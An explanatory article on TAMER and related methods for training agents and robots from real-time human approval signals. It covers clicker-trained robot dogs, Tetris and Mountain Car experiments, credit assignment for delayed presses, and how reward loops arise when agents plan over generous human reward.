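# Training agents and robots with real-time human approval signals: TAMER, its successors and the cost in human attention

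## Training by approval and disapproval

In real-time human feedback, a person watches a software agent or robot and teaches it by signaling approval or disapproval as it acts. The person does not need to know how to program or be able to do the task. The best-known method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), introduced by Knox and Stone (2008), then computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin.

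Li, Hung and colleagues ran typical sessions of this kind in 2013 for *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. The trainer opens a web page and watches a program play Tetris. The program decides where each falling piece lands, and completed rows disappear. The trainer presses "/" to approve of a placement, which makes the screen flash blue, or "z" to disapprove, which makes it flash red. One press counts as +1 or -1, and pressing again makes the signal stronger. The trainer can also pause the game or change the speed of the pieces, but can teach only with the two keys. A similar Tetris study, *How humans teach agents* by Knox, Glass and colleagues, capped the signal for each placement at 4 in either direction and let trainers judge the last piece for as long as the next one was falling.

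### Clickers, dogs and robot dogs

Animal trainers had worked in much this way for decades. Some use a clicker, a small metal device that makes a short, sharp sound. The sound means nothing to a dog at first, so the trainer follows each click with a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the click alone visibly excites the dog. The trainer can then use the click to mark the exact moment when the dog does something right. To teach a clockwise spin, the trainer first clicks at the slightest turn of the head to the right. Once the dog turns its head reliably, the trainer clicks only when its body starts to follow, and keeps raising the standard until the dog spins all the way round and earns the treat. Psychologists call this procedure shaping. The trainer adds the command word after the dog has learned the trick.

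A click is useful because food takes longer to deliver. Feng (2016) recounts in *How clicker training works* that a delay between behaviour and consequence slows an animal's learning of new behaviours, and that laboratory studies have found that a signal during the delay can partly offset this effect. It is much less clear whether a clicker works better than food alone in ordinary dog training, though the case for quick feedback does not depend on that. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues described the evidence for the clicker's superiority as largely anecdotal and set up three experiments to test it.

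Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, applied clicker training to an enhanced AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog, so that owners could teach it unusual tricks and sequences of actions. Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, describes the method in detail. They had first tried a simpler method, in which the robot performed random behaviours and the trainer said "SIT" when it happened to sit down. This did not work with a large repertoire because the trainer had to wait too long for the right behaviour.

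In the clicker version, the word "good" replaces the click, and a pat on the head or "Bravo" replaces the treat. The robot's software contains a graph of ready-made behaviours, with a probability for each move from one behaviour to another. When the robot hears "good", it tries behaviours close to the one it just performed. Suppose the trainer wants it to dig. The robot sits down, and the trainer says "good". It pushes with both front legs, and the trainer stays quiet. It lifts its left front paw as if to wave hello, which is closer to digging because digging uses that paw, so the trainer says "good" again. When it finally digs, the trainer says "Bravo" and adds the command word.

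At this point the robot cannot tell whether the command means digging or the whole routine of sitting, waving and digging. At the next command it performs the whole routine and, if it hears no "Bravo", tries shorter versions until it does. Deciding which earlier actions a signal refers to is the problem of credit assignment, which also arose in later systems.

In *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, Blumberg, Downie and colleagues (2002) built an animated dog that people could clicker-train. The dog learned to treat sound patterns as cues for actions and could build new actions from the movements available to it.

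Kaplan and Oudeyer believed they were the first to base a robot-training technique on clicker training. They may have been, but robots had already learned from well-timed rewards. In *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997), a mobile robot learned several distinct tasks through a computational model of shaping. Knox and Stone (2009) made a more serious criticism in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, which was that neither team had measured its dog against an explicit standard of performance and that it remained unclear whether the methods would work on more complex tasks. AIBO's trainers were mostly picking out and naming behaviours that Sony's engineers had already programmed, whereas a Tetris program has to choose well on boards that neither it nor its trainer has seen.

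### Learning from a score

Machines usually learn such choices through reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses trial and error to get better at collecting a numerical score. The terms are easiest to learn from a small example, such as a wheeled robot in a corridor of five floor tiles with a charging dock on tile 5.

The state is the situation the robot is in, which here is the number of its tile. An action is something the robot can do in that state, and here it can roll forward one tile, roll back one tile or stay put. In each step the robot observes its state and takes one action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and the best policy in this corridor is to roll forward on every tile.

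The robot does not start with that policy. A programmer gives it a task reward, a score built into the task, of 10 points for reaching the dock and 0 for anything else. The robot then tries to maximise not the next reward but a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ...

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot is on tile 2. If it goes straight to the dock, it collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, which are worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it wastes two steps first, the same 10 points are worth only 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, so reaching the dock sooner has a higher value. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so every action on tile 2 has a value of 0 and moving forward is valued no higher than moving back.

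Learning from task reward therefore requires looking ahead, and it starts slowly. The robot has to reach the dock by chance at least once before it has any information, and then work out which of its earlier moves helped it get there. This hardly matters in a corridor of five tiles. But Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) noted in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that agents that start from nothing often need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of trials on harder tasks. A robotic car cannot make a thousand attempts at a mountain road.

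A person now stands in the corridor with two buttons, one for approval and one for disapproval. When the robot rolls from tile 2 to tile 3, the person presses the approval button immediately, without waiting for the robot to reach the dock. The person knows where the dock is, so their approval already takes into account where the move leads.

### The problem without a task reward

Knox and Stone built their work on this difference. Researchers normally describe a task such as the corridor as a Markov decision process. Knox and Stone removed the reward function from this description, which left five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states.

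What remains is what they called the Shaping Problem. The agent receives a sequence of states s1, s2 and so on, and chooses an action in each. From a person who is watching, it also receives occasional positive and negative signals h1, h2 and so on, which correlate with that person's opinion of what it has just been doing. From these alone it must find the best policy it can. (In the reinforcement learning literature, "shaping" more often means adding an extra reward to the task's own. Knox and Stone used the word in the animal trainer's sense and kept the two apart.)

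Other researchers had already let people train agents with rewards. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, for instance, had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen, but it added the human signals to the task reward and maximised the total. Knox and Stone had several reasons for leaving the task reward out. Some goals are hard to express as a score, such as driving fast while staying on the road and avoiding obstacles. The right behaviour sometimes depends on one person's preferences, which may change during training. Most people also cannot write a reward function. In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained agents on a driving task. Nobody told them how the agents learned, and at least a quarter of each group did not know how to program.

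In 2008 Knox and Stone wrote that behaviour is correct if and only if the trainer deems it correct. But in their 2009 formal statement of the problem, the trainer also understands a performance measure fixed in advance, and they judged the finished policies by that measure. They asked trainers to aim for the highest game score, which the agent itself did not use. An agent could therefore satisfy its trainer completely and still play Tetris badly, if the trainer had a poor idea of how to play well. Knox and Stone accepted this and expected an agent's performance to be limited by the information its trainer gave it. For a household robot with no official score, the trainer's opinion would be the only standard by which to judge its behaviour.

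### Watching every step, signalling at some

A human trainer differs from a reward function, which returns a number at every step, even if that number is usually zero. Under the problem statement, a trainer may respond at any step, but the agent can count on only occasional signals. In a fast task, a trainer can hardly respond more often than that.

The driving task in the 2009 experiments was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car sits between two steep hills and must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that no one can react to what they see in less than 200 milliseconds. Even the quickest key press therefore arrives when the car is already on a later action, and each press has to count as feedback on a series of actions. In ten minutes the car takes about 4,000 steps. A busy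 trainer who pressed a key every two seconds would give 300 signals in that time, leaving more than 90 percent of the steps without one.

People give few signals when the agent takes several steps per second, but they respond more often in slower tasks. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, and people responded to most placements. Knox and colleagues plotted the first 40 steps of one training run, in which the trainer stayed silent only six times. Instructions also affect how often people respond. After finding that people responded very often when asked to press a key for each good or bad move, the researchers asked the next group to press only when they felt it necessary to reward or punish, and the rate went down.

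In both cases, the trainer has to watch continuously. A trainer who lets forty steps pass without responding must still watch all of them to know that none called for a response. Silence might mean that the agent is doing fine or that the trainer has looked away, so Knox and Stone had their agents learn nothing from it. Counting key presses therefore greatly underestimates the attention that training takes, meaning the time and mental effort of watching, judging and responding.

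### Why the trainer's time matters

People can also teach a machine in other ways, each with different demands on the teacher. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, often by remote control, and the agent learns to copy it. When giving advice, the person tells the agent what to do under a certain condition, which requires knowing why things are going wrong, not just that they are. In a clip comparison, the person watches two short recordings of behaviour and says which is better, and the agent need not be running at the time.

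Giving approval requires less skill than the first two methods. Someone who could never fly a model helicopter can still see when one is about to crash. Knox and Stone also argued that approval takes less mental effort, since judging a performance is easier than giving one. That is plausible, but they offered it as an intuition, without measurements.

Time is a harder constraint than skill. A robot that acts ten times per second needs nearly 17 minutes to gather 10,000 steps of experience, and, as Knox and colleagues observed, a faster processor doesn't shorten that. If a trainer must watch every step, the trainer has to be there the whole time. A simulated agent that learns from a programmed score can run overnight at many times normal speed, but one that learns from a person has to run at a pace the person can follow. Slowing the simulation down gives the trainer more time to judge each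 action, but it lengthens the session and, as Knox and Stone warned, may change the character of the task. It may not be possible to slow down a real helicopter at all.

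## How TAMER learns from button presses

A TAMER agent uses its trainer's key presses to learn a human reward model, a function that takes a state and an action and predicts the signal the trainer would give. To act, the agent runs every available action through the model and takes the one with the highest predicted signal. Knox and Stone write H for the trainer's judgement of each action in each state, which nobody can observe directly, and Ĥ for the agent's estimate of it.

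TAMER uses supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A photo-sorting program learns from pictures that people have labelled "cat" or "dog", and a TAMER agent learns from actions that a person has labelled with a number. Unlike with the photographs, the person labels the actions while the agent is already playing. Many actions never get a label, and in a fast task each label comes too late to show exactly which action it belongs to.

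### One press, one correction

A Tetris board of 10 by 20 cells has more than 2^200 possible states. The agent will almost never see the same board twice, so it has to apply what it learns on one board to others. Knox and Stone's 2008 agent therefore describes each board by 22 numbers, or features. These include the height of each column, the differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them. To describe a placement, the agent predicts the resulting board and subtracts the old features from the new ones. This gives a list of changes, such as two more holes and a tallest column one row higher.

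The agent keeps one weight (w) for each feature. To predict the signal for a placement, it multiplies each change (Δf) by its weight and adds up the results:

Ĥ(s, a) = w1·Δf1 + w2·Δf2 + ... + w22·Δf22

All the weights start at zero, so at first every placement has a predicted signal of zero and the agent picks at random. It then goes through the same loop for every piece:

1. It adds up the trainer's presses for an earlier placement, which gives the signal h.
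2. It subtracts the signal that the model predicts for that placement. The difference is the error.
3. It corrects every weight: new wi = old wi + α × error × Δfi.
4. It predicts the signal for each legal placement of the current piece and takes the highest, breaking ties at random.

The step size α (alpha) sets how far one signal can move the weights. Knox and Stone used 0.01 or less, and in the 2008 agent it was the only number they had to tune by hand.

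To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the model has only two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, and that both weights stand at -0.1. The agent lays a piece across a gap, which creates three holes and raises the tallest column by two rows. The model predicts 3 × (-0.1) + 2 × (-0.1) = -0.5. The trainer thinks worse of the move than that and presses the disapproval key twice, so h = -2 and the error is -2 - (-0.5) = -1.5. With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are:

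- holes: -0.1 + 0.01 × (-1.5) × 3 = -0.145
- height: -0.1 + 0.01 × (-1.5) × 2 = -0.13

Suppose the next piece can go in one of two spots. The first would create one hole without raising the tallest column, and the second would create no holes but raise the tallest column by one row. Before the correction, the agent predicted a signal of -0.1 for both. Now it predicts -0.145 for the first and -0.13 for the second, so it chooses the second. The trainer never gave separate feedback on holes or height. The correction lowered the prediction more for a hole than for an extra row because the bad placement had created more holes than it added rows.

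After one signal, the model would predict -0.695 for the same bad placement, still far from -2. The predictions may never reach the trainer's actual values in a short training session, but Knox and Stone only needed the agent to rank actions as the trainer would, so that Ĥ(s, a1) is greater than Ĥ(s, a2) exactly when H(s, a1) is greater than H(s, a2). An agent that predicts -0.3 and -0.1 for two moves makes the same choice as one that correctly predicts -3 and -1.

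A small, constant step size also suits a trainer whose standards rise over time, as a clicker trainer's do, because newer signals gradually override older ones. If the agent gave every signal equal weight, praise for a clumsy early move would count as much as a stricter judgement an hour later. Knox and colleagues suspected that people who train software also raise their standards, but they had not tested this.

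TAMER's model has to predict the human's signal from the action as well as the state. When Knox and colleagues tried predicting it from the state alone in Tetris, the agent learned nothing appreciable. They explained that a model of states has to rank an enormous number of boards correctly, while a model of actions only has to rank the best placement first among those available on the current board. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) gives the median number of possible placements for a falling piece as 17.

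Tetris is slow enough for the trainer to judge each placement separately, but the feedback still takes effect one piece late. The trainer judges a placement while the next piece is falling, when the agent has already decided where that piece will go, so the agent can repeat a bad move once before the disapproval changes its behavior.

### No looking ahead

Knox and Stone published instructions for turning an existing reinforcement learning program into a TAMER agent, mostly by removing parts of it. The instructions start from Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from task reward. For each action, Sarsa estimates the discounted total of the rewards that will follow. After each step, it corrects that estimate using the reward it just received and its estimate for the next action.

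To convert Sarsa to TAMER, a programmer sets the discount factor to 0, which removes the estimate of future reward from the correction. The trainer's signal replaces the task reward, and the agent skips the correction whenever the signal is 0. The programmer also removes eligibility traces, which pass rewards back to earlier steps, and makes the agent always take the action it ranks highest.

An agent with a discount factor of 0 is myopic, meaning it tries to maximize only the next signal. It can still do well because the trainer, like the person in the corridor, has already looked ahead. Knox and colleagues gave the example of checkers, in which a person who knows the game can disapprove of a bad move at once, even if it doesn't lose a piece right away.

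Other researchers who trained agents with human signals had also kept the discount factor low, though above 0. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed the earlier projects and found values such as 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. With programmed rewards, researchers rarely set it below 0.9.

TAMER's simplicity makes more work for the trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) conceded in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the trainer of a myopic agent has to micromanage it. If the agent could plan, the trainer might approve only when it reached the goal and let it find its own way. A TAMER agent has to learn from the trainer to turn left at this corner and right at the next. The trainer therefore has to keep watching and repeatedly judge which action leads toward the goal, a hard calculation that the agent avoids.

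### Silence

When the trainer presses no button, h is 0 and the agent skips the correction, because the trainer may just have looked away. The agent treats the action as an unlabeled example.

Treating silence as a score of zero can make an agent abandon the behavior its trainer prefers. Suppose a trainer's approval has raised the model's prediction to +0.8 for one way of placing a piece and to +0.2 for a worse way. The trainer is content and stops pressing. The agent keeps choosing the better placement because its prediction is higher, so only that placement receives zeros. If each zero closed a tenth of the gap between the prediction and 0, and the other prediction stayed the same, the better placement would fall below 0.2 after fourteen silent repeats. The agent would then switch to the worse placement, even though the trainer had not changed their mind.

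Skipping silent steps prevents this but loses information when a trainer stays silent on purpose. A trainer who approves of every good move and ignores every bad one teaches the agent only about the good ones. Later researchers built agents that try to interpret silence, but Knox and Stone's rule is still used. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of agents that learn from a trainer's voice, left the model unchanged when no signal came.

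The model also lets the agent carry on after the trainer has gone, because it can predict a signal for any board. The agent keeps choosing the placements that it predicts the trainer would have liked best. In the first Tetris experiment, most trainers had stopped giving signals by the end of the fifth game, and their agents played the remaining games with fixed weights. The agent therefore needs human attention only during training, provided that the trainer has taught it enough before leaving.

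### Trying new things without experimenting

Reinforcement learning agents usually set aside some of their actions for exploration, which means trying something that looks inferior in case it turns out to be better. Without exploration, an agent that found a small reward early on might never discover a larger one. TAMER agents, however, almost always choose greedily, meaning that they take the action with the highest predicted signal.

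The trainer prevents this by pressing the disapproval key each time the agent repeats a poor action. The prediction for that action falls with each press until it drops below the prediction for some other action, which the agent then takes instead. If that action is also poor, the trainer disapproves of it too. Knox and Stone gave their Tetris trainers similar instructions. If the agent was not doing what a trainer wanted, the trainer could disapprove more often and approve less often until the desired move appeared, and then reward it heavily.

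How well this works depends on the trainer's knowledge and patience. Knox and Stone noted that an agent needs another way to explore if there are actions the trainer does not know about or cannot judge. A trainer who rewards mediocre actions too readily causes a similar problem. If a mediocre action has earned +1 and every alternative is still at 0, a greedy agent will keep repeating the mediocre one. Knox and Stone worried about this in their driving task and warned trainers that merely getting the car to the goal was not good enough.

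In an experiment from *How humans teach agents*, Knox and colleagues later compared greedy Tetris agents with agents designed to misbehave. Nineteen people trained greedy agents, and sixty others trained agents that sometimes chose a placement other than their top-ranked one, occasionally the lowest-ranked. The researchers then froze what each agent had learned and had them all play greedily. The agents that had been greedy throughout cleared significantly more lines. The other agents may have received feedback that mostly helped them tell mediocre moves from bad ones, or their trainers may have become frustrated.

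The result supports greedy choice, but exploration could still be useful. Knox and colleagues had designed the bad moves to make trainers give more feedback, not to find better placements. An agent that tried only promising alternatives might have done better.

### Working out what a late press refers to

In Mountain Car, a step lasts about 150 milliseconds, so the agent has taken further actions by the time a key press arrives. If it credited each signal to its latest action, it would learn mostly from feedback meant for earlier actions.

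In 2008 Knox and Stone suggested using eligibility traces for fast tasks. These would apply each signal to all earlier actions, giving less weight to older ones. But the most weight would then go to the latest action, which the trainer has had no time to react to. In 2009 they replaced the traces with a method based on how long people take to respond.

The method starts from a probability distribution f for the delay between an action and the signal it prompts. The agent assumes that each signal refers to a single step, and asks how likely it is to have been each of the recent ones. If the i-th most recent step began ti seconds before the signal and ended ti-1 seconds before it, its credit is

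ci = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = ti-1 to x = ti

where t0 = 0. This is the area under the curve f between the two times, and the credits of all the steps add up to 1.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used the simplest possible curve. They assumed that a delay is never shorter than 0.2 seconds or longer than 0.6 seconds, and that every delay in between is equally likely. The curve is therefore flat. The window is 0.4 seconds wide, so its height must be 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for the total area to be 1. The credit of a step is 2.5 times the number of seconds it spent inside the window. The agent checks for key presses once per step, and counting back from that moment gives:

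| When the step took place | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest step gets nothing, since no one could have reacted to it yet. Anything more than 0.6 seconds old gets nothing either.

The agent then blends the four steps into one example. It multiplies the features of each step by that step's credit, adds them up and corrects the weights as if the result were a single action. Suppose the model's predictions for the four steps, from latest to earliest, are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and -0.2. The blended prediction is

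0 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.375 × (-0.2) = 0.1

If the trainer has pressed the approval key once, h = 1 and the error is 0.9. The agent changes each weight by α × 0.9 × the blended value of its feature, so steps with more credit have more influence on the change.

Some of this credit will go to the wrong actions. For example, the car may have been accelerating left, then switch to the right at the perfect moment and keep accelerating right. If the trainer approves of the switch within a quarter of a second, the switch gets a credit of 0.25 and the two earlier steps, in which the car was still accelerating left, share the other 0.75. If the trainer takes half a second, the switch gets 0.375 and the rest goes to later steps, in which the car was already accelerating right. Knox and Stone accepted that the assumption of a single target would sometimes be wrong, but expected the effect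 to be small because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps. That is reasonable in Mountain Car, where a good run contains only a few changes of direction and most neighbouring steps involve the same action. Spreading the credit would do more harm in a task where the right action changes several times a second.

A flat curve also describes human reactions only crudely. Knox and colleagues had proposed a more realistic one, a gamma distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. They based it on a 1984 study in which the psychologist William Hockley timed people as they searched a display and pressed a button. Few responses came very early, most came soon afterwards and a few came much later. Knox and colleagues also suggested giving each trainer a reaction test before the session and adjusting the curve to the result, since some people are slower and some tasks are harder to judge.

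Later versions of TAMER kept the idea of credit but used it differently. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal gave each step its own label instead of blending several steps into one example. According to *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), the label is the sum of the shares a step receives from all the signals near it. With the Mountain Car numbers, a step might get 0.25 from one approval and 0.375 from another two steps later, for a label of 0.625. A trainer who presses more often therefore produces stronger labels. Deep TAMER, a version for image inputs, also weights steps by delay.

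However the agent divides up the credit, it only has to consider actions from less than a second of its past, while an agent that learns from the final result of a game has to consider the whole game. Knox and Stone regarded this as the main advantage of an attentive trainer. If the trainer's attention lapses and a response takes two seconds, the action that prompted it falls outside the window, and the agent credits three unrelated steps instead.

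### The Tetris experiment

Nine people trained Tetris agents for the 2008 and 2009 papers. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. They pressed "p" to approve and "n" to disapprove. Everyone practised before the session that counted, which lasted ten games, or about 15 minutes. The prize for training the best agent was a choice of Russian vodka or a meal.

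By the third game the agents were clearing 65.89 lines per game on average, and they did not improve much after that. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that had learned from the game's score:

| Method | Best average, lines per game | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
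| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last three are batch methods, which play many games before they change anything. The genetic algorithm, for example, tests a population of players, keeps the highest scorers and breeds new players from them. It had not begun to improve after 500 games, and a TAMER trainer would have finished training a tolerably good agent long before then. But by the end of its own training, the genetic algorithm was clearing almost 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agent.

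Knox and Stone had also tried Sarsa on Tetris themselves, and it reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Only one earlier agent, a variant of the relational method, came close to TAMER's early learning speed. It cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but it had lost its skill by the fifth and ended up playing worse than random. When one of the two researchers kept training a TAMER agent for longer, its performance did not collapse in this way.

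The comparison has weaknesses. The 65.89 average comes from one game by each of nine agents, and Tetris scores vary widely from game to game. A single game of 809 lines noticeably raised the average for the ninth game. Algorta and Şimşek also warn that small differences between versions of Tetris lead to very large differences in scores. For instance, the genetic algorithm's reported 480 million lines in 2005 came from a player that could see the next piece as well as the current one. Policy iteration had a different head start, because it began with hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines per game. These weaknesses don't change the main finding that TAMER learned to play decently much faster but ended up much worse, because both gaps are far too large.

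It is less clear why the agents stopped improving so early. Most trainers said they did not think they could teach their agent to play any better. The board features cannot fully explain this, because policy iteration used nearly the same ones and cleared thousands of lines. Knox and Stone mainly suspected the way TAMER corrects its weights, a little at a time with a constant step size. Sarsa does the same and also does badly on Tetris.

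They also suspected that a simple weighted sum might be able to rank the best placement first, but not also match the size of the trainer's signals. A batch method that searches for good weights only has to do the first. TAMER has to do both, and the signals it must match include those for terrible placements that a good player would never consider.

Human knowledge of Tetris probably did not limit TAMER's performance at the game. Algorta and Şimşek recount that until 2008 the best Tetris program was one that Pierre Dellacherie had tuned by hand. Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, chose six features and adjusted their weights by trial and error, and the resulting program cleared 660,000 lines on average. He had to understand the program in a way that TAMER's trainers did not, but his success suggests that an ordinary player may know far more about Tetris than a few hundred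 key presses can convey.

In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010), Knox and Stone estimated the final performance of an improved TAMER agent at five to ten times the original figure, or roughly 330 to 660 lines, though they called this estimate anecdotal. *How humans teach agents* gives firmer numbers from 79 trainers, many of whom had agents designed to misbehave. After about 720 placements, 47 of the 79 agents cleared more than 100 lines per game, while 23, almost a third, cleared one line or none. Only two cleared between 5 and 20. Most trainers ended up with either a good player or a useless one, so an average would describe few of their results.

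The batch methods' scores also rose, and by 2013 other researchers had reached 51 million lines in Tetris with a reinforcement learning method. Human approval was never a competitive way to train the best possible Tetris player.

### The Mountain Car experiment

Mountain Car tested whether TAMER could work in a fast-moving task. The agent can accelerate left or right, or do neither, and the score is the number of steps it takes to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Trainers were told to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up. They were then told to press immediately after each behaviour they wanted to judge and never in anticipation, because the formula assigns credit only to past behaviour.

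Each of the nineteen trainers trained three agents, giving each agent twenty trips up the hill. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice and reported the other two. They compared these with two versions of Sarsa that used the same kind of model as the TAMER agent. They had tuned Sarsa-3 to get the best total score over its first 3 trips and Sarsa-20 to get the best total over its first 20. This comparison was much fairer than the Tetris one because all the agents faced the same task and the Sarsa agents had been carefully tuned for it.

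On average, the TAMER agents were consistently faster up the hill than Sarsa-3. They also beat Sarsa-20 for the first five trips, after which the two were about equal. Over all twenty trips, TAMER took fewer steps than either. But results varied considerably by trainer. Agents from the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents from the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20, which learns without anyone watching.

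Part of this gap may be luck. Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers from the same three runs, so the top group will include some people whose agents did well by chance. A background in computer science did not explain the gap, since the four trainers without one did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

The count of trips also leaves out the preparation on both sides of the comparison. Knox and Stone found good settings for Sarsa by changing one at a time, testing the agent and repeating this at least fifty times, which takes many trips up the hill. The trainers had practised driving and had already trained one agent. With a real car, every failed attempt would cost money, so it would matter a great deal which parts of this preparation could be done in a simulator.

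Knox and Stone concluded from the two experiments that human-trained agents become good sooner, while well-tuned automatic learners end up better after many more attempts. Both tasks provide solid evidence for the first claim. Evidence for the second comes almost entirely from Tetris, since Sarsa-20 only matched the human-trained agents in Mountain Car and that experiment stopped after twenty trips. Knox and Stone proposed using the trainer's feedback at the start and task reward for fine-tuning.

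## What a trainer's signal means

In the corridor, the robot rolls from tile 3 to tile 4, the trainer presses the approval button, and the robot receives +1. The number doesn't show whether the trainer was grading the move, rewarding it, noting an improvement or confirming that the move was correct. Researchers have built learning methods on all four readings, and a robot can learn opposite things from the same presses depending on the method.

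| What +1 means | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|
| This action deserves a grade of +1, counting everything it will lead to | Learns to predict grades and takes the action with the highest one |
| Here is one point of reward | Looks for the behaviour that collects the most points over time |
| This was better than what you usually do here | Makes the action more likely |
| This was probably the right action | Weighs the press as evidence about which action is right |

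### A grade for the action

A TAMER agent treats a trainer's button press as a complete judgment of an action, including its later effects. This works as long as the trainer keeps rating better actions higher, which a trainer who praises less as the agent improves doesn't do.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which praise makes a TAMER agent behave worse. They wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay, using a burst of quick approvals that added up to one strong signal, and then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they approved once, it drove forward.

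Suppose the model had been predicting +3 for staying and +2 for driving. The trainer meant the single press as "good, carry on", but the agent treated it as a value of only +1 for staying and lowered its prediction for staying below the one for driving. The researchers set up this case on purpose, but a trainer could easily do the same by accident.

### Reward to be added up

If the trainer's signal is treated as ordinary reinforcement learning reward, +1 is a point, and the agent tries to collect as many points as it can over time. With a discount factor near 1, this could spare the trainer from micromanaging the agent, which might even find a better route than the trainer knew.

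Knox and Stone found that human trainers tend to spoil this plan by being generous. In the corridor, a trainer might give +1 whenever the robot rolls forward and an average of -0.6 when it rolls back, because some of the backward moves go unpunished. At the dock the trainer presses five times, for +5, and the task ends. Now consider a robot that shuttles between tiles 3 and 4 for ever. It earns +1 and -0.6 in turn, or 0.2 a step on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth about

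0.2 + 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.99² × 0.2 + ... = 0.2 / (1 - 0.99) = 20

The robot receives a reward of 5 for docking and nothing afterwards. A robot that maximises long-term reward will therefore shuttle back and forth and never dock, even though the trainer has rewarded docking more than any other move. In this example, shuttling is worth more than docking at any discount factor above roughly 0.96. At a discount factor of 1, the value of shuttling is infinite, so no finite reward for docking could exceed it. A myopic robot on tile 4 docks because it compares only the immediate rewards, +5 and -0.6.

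Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem. It depends on trainers giving more approval than disapproval, as nearly all do. In Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Over whole sessions, about 70 percent of the signals were positive. Knox and Stone checked 46 of their own trainers from Tetris and Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive reward.

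To see how much damage this does, Knox and Stone used the reward models that 19 people had taught in the Mountain Car experiment as reward functions for new agents. They tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1 and gave each agent 4,000 trips. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, with the car still short of the goal when time ran out. At 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, agents collected more predicted human reward per trip at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, even though they performed the task worse.

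Those people had trained myopic agents, though, and might have pressed differently for an agent that looked ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment, in which people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 tiles. The shortest route took 19 moves. The agents used an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which learns a human reward model as TAMER does but uses it to plan. About 40 times per step, it recalculates the value of every tile:

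V(s) = the highest available value of Ĥ(s, a) + γ·V(s′)

Here s′ is the tile that action a leads to. The maze was so small that the agent always had a nearly perfect plan for collecting the reward it predicted, so any failure to find the water did not result from poor planning.

Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 trainers whose sessions counted, 35 had taught a reward model that contained at least one profitable loop. Some trainers noticed a problem and adapted. With myopic agents, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, but at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward still left a profitable loop in the maze.

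A trainer could avoid the loops by giving only punishment, since the agent would then hurry to end the task. But it would end the task in any way available, including by jumping into a pit if the maze had one close to the start.

Knox and Stone found that making the task continue was a better remedy. When the robot reaches the goal, it returns to the start and can earn more reward. In the corridor, the trip from tile 1 to the dock earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8 in four steps, or 2 a step, ten times as much as shuttling. A trainer who is generous overall then does no harm, because adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of all endless behaviours equally.

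Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well. They reported this as the first consistent success in training a non-myopic agent with live human reward.

Many of the far-sighted agents had also learned where the goal was, while the myopic ones had learned which way to turn on each tile. Knox and Stone started the agents that had mastered the maze from each of ten tiles off the best route. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from every tile, though these agents may have visited more of those tiles during training. When the researchers blocked the best route just before the goal, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did at 0.9, and none did at 0 or 0.7.

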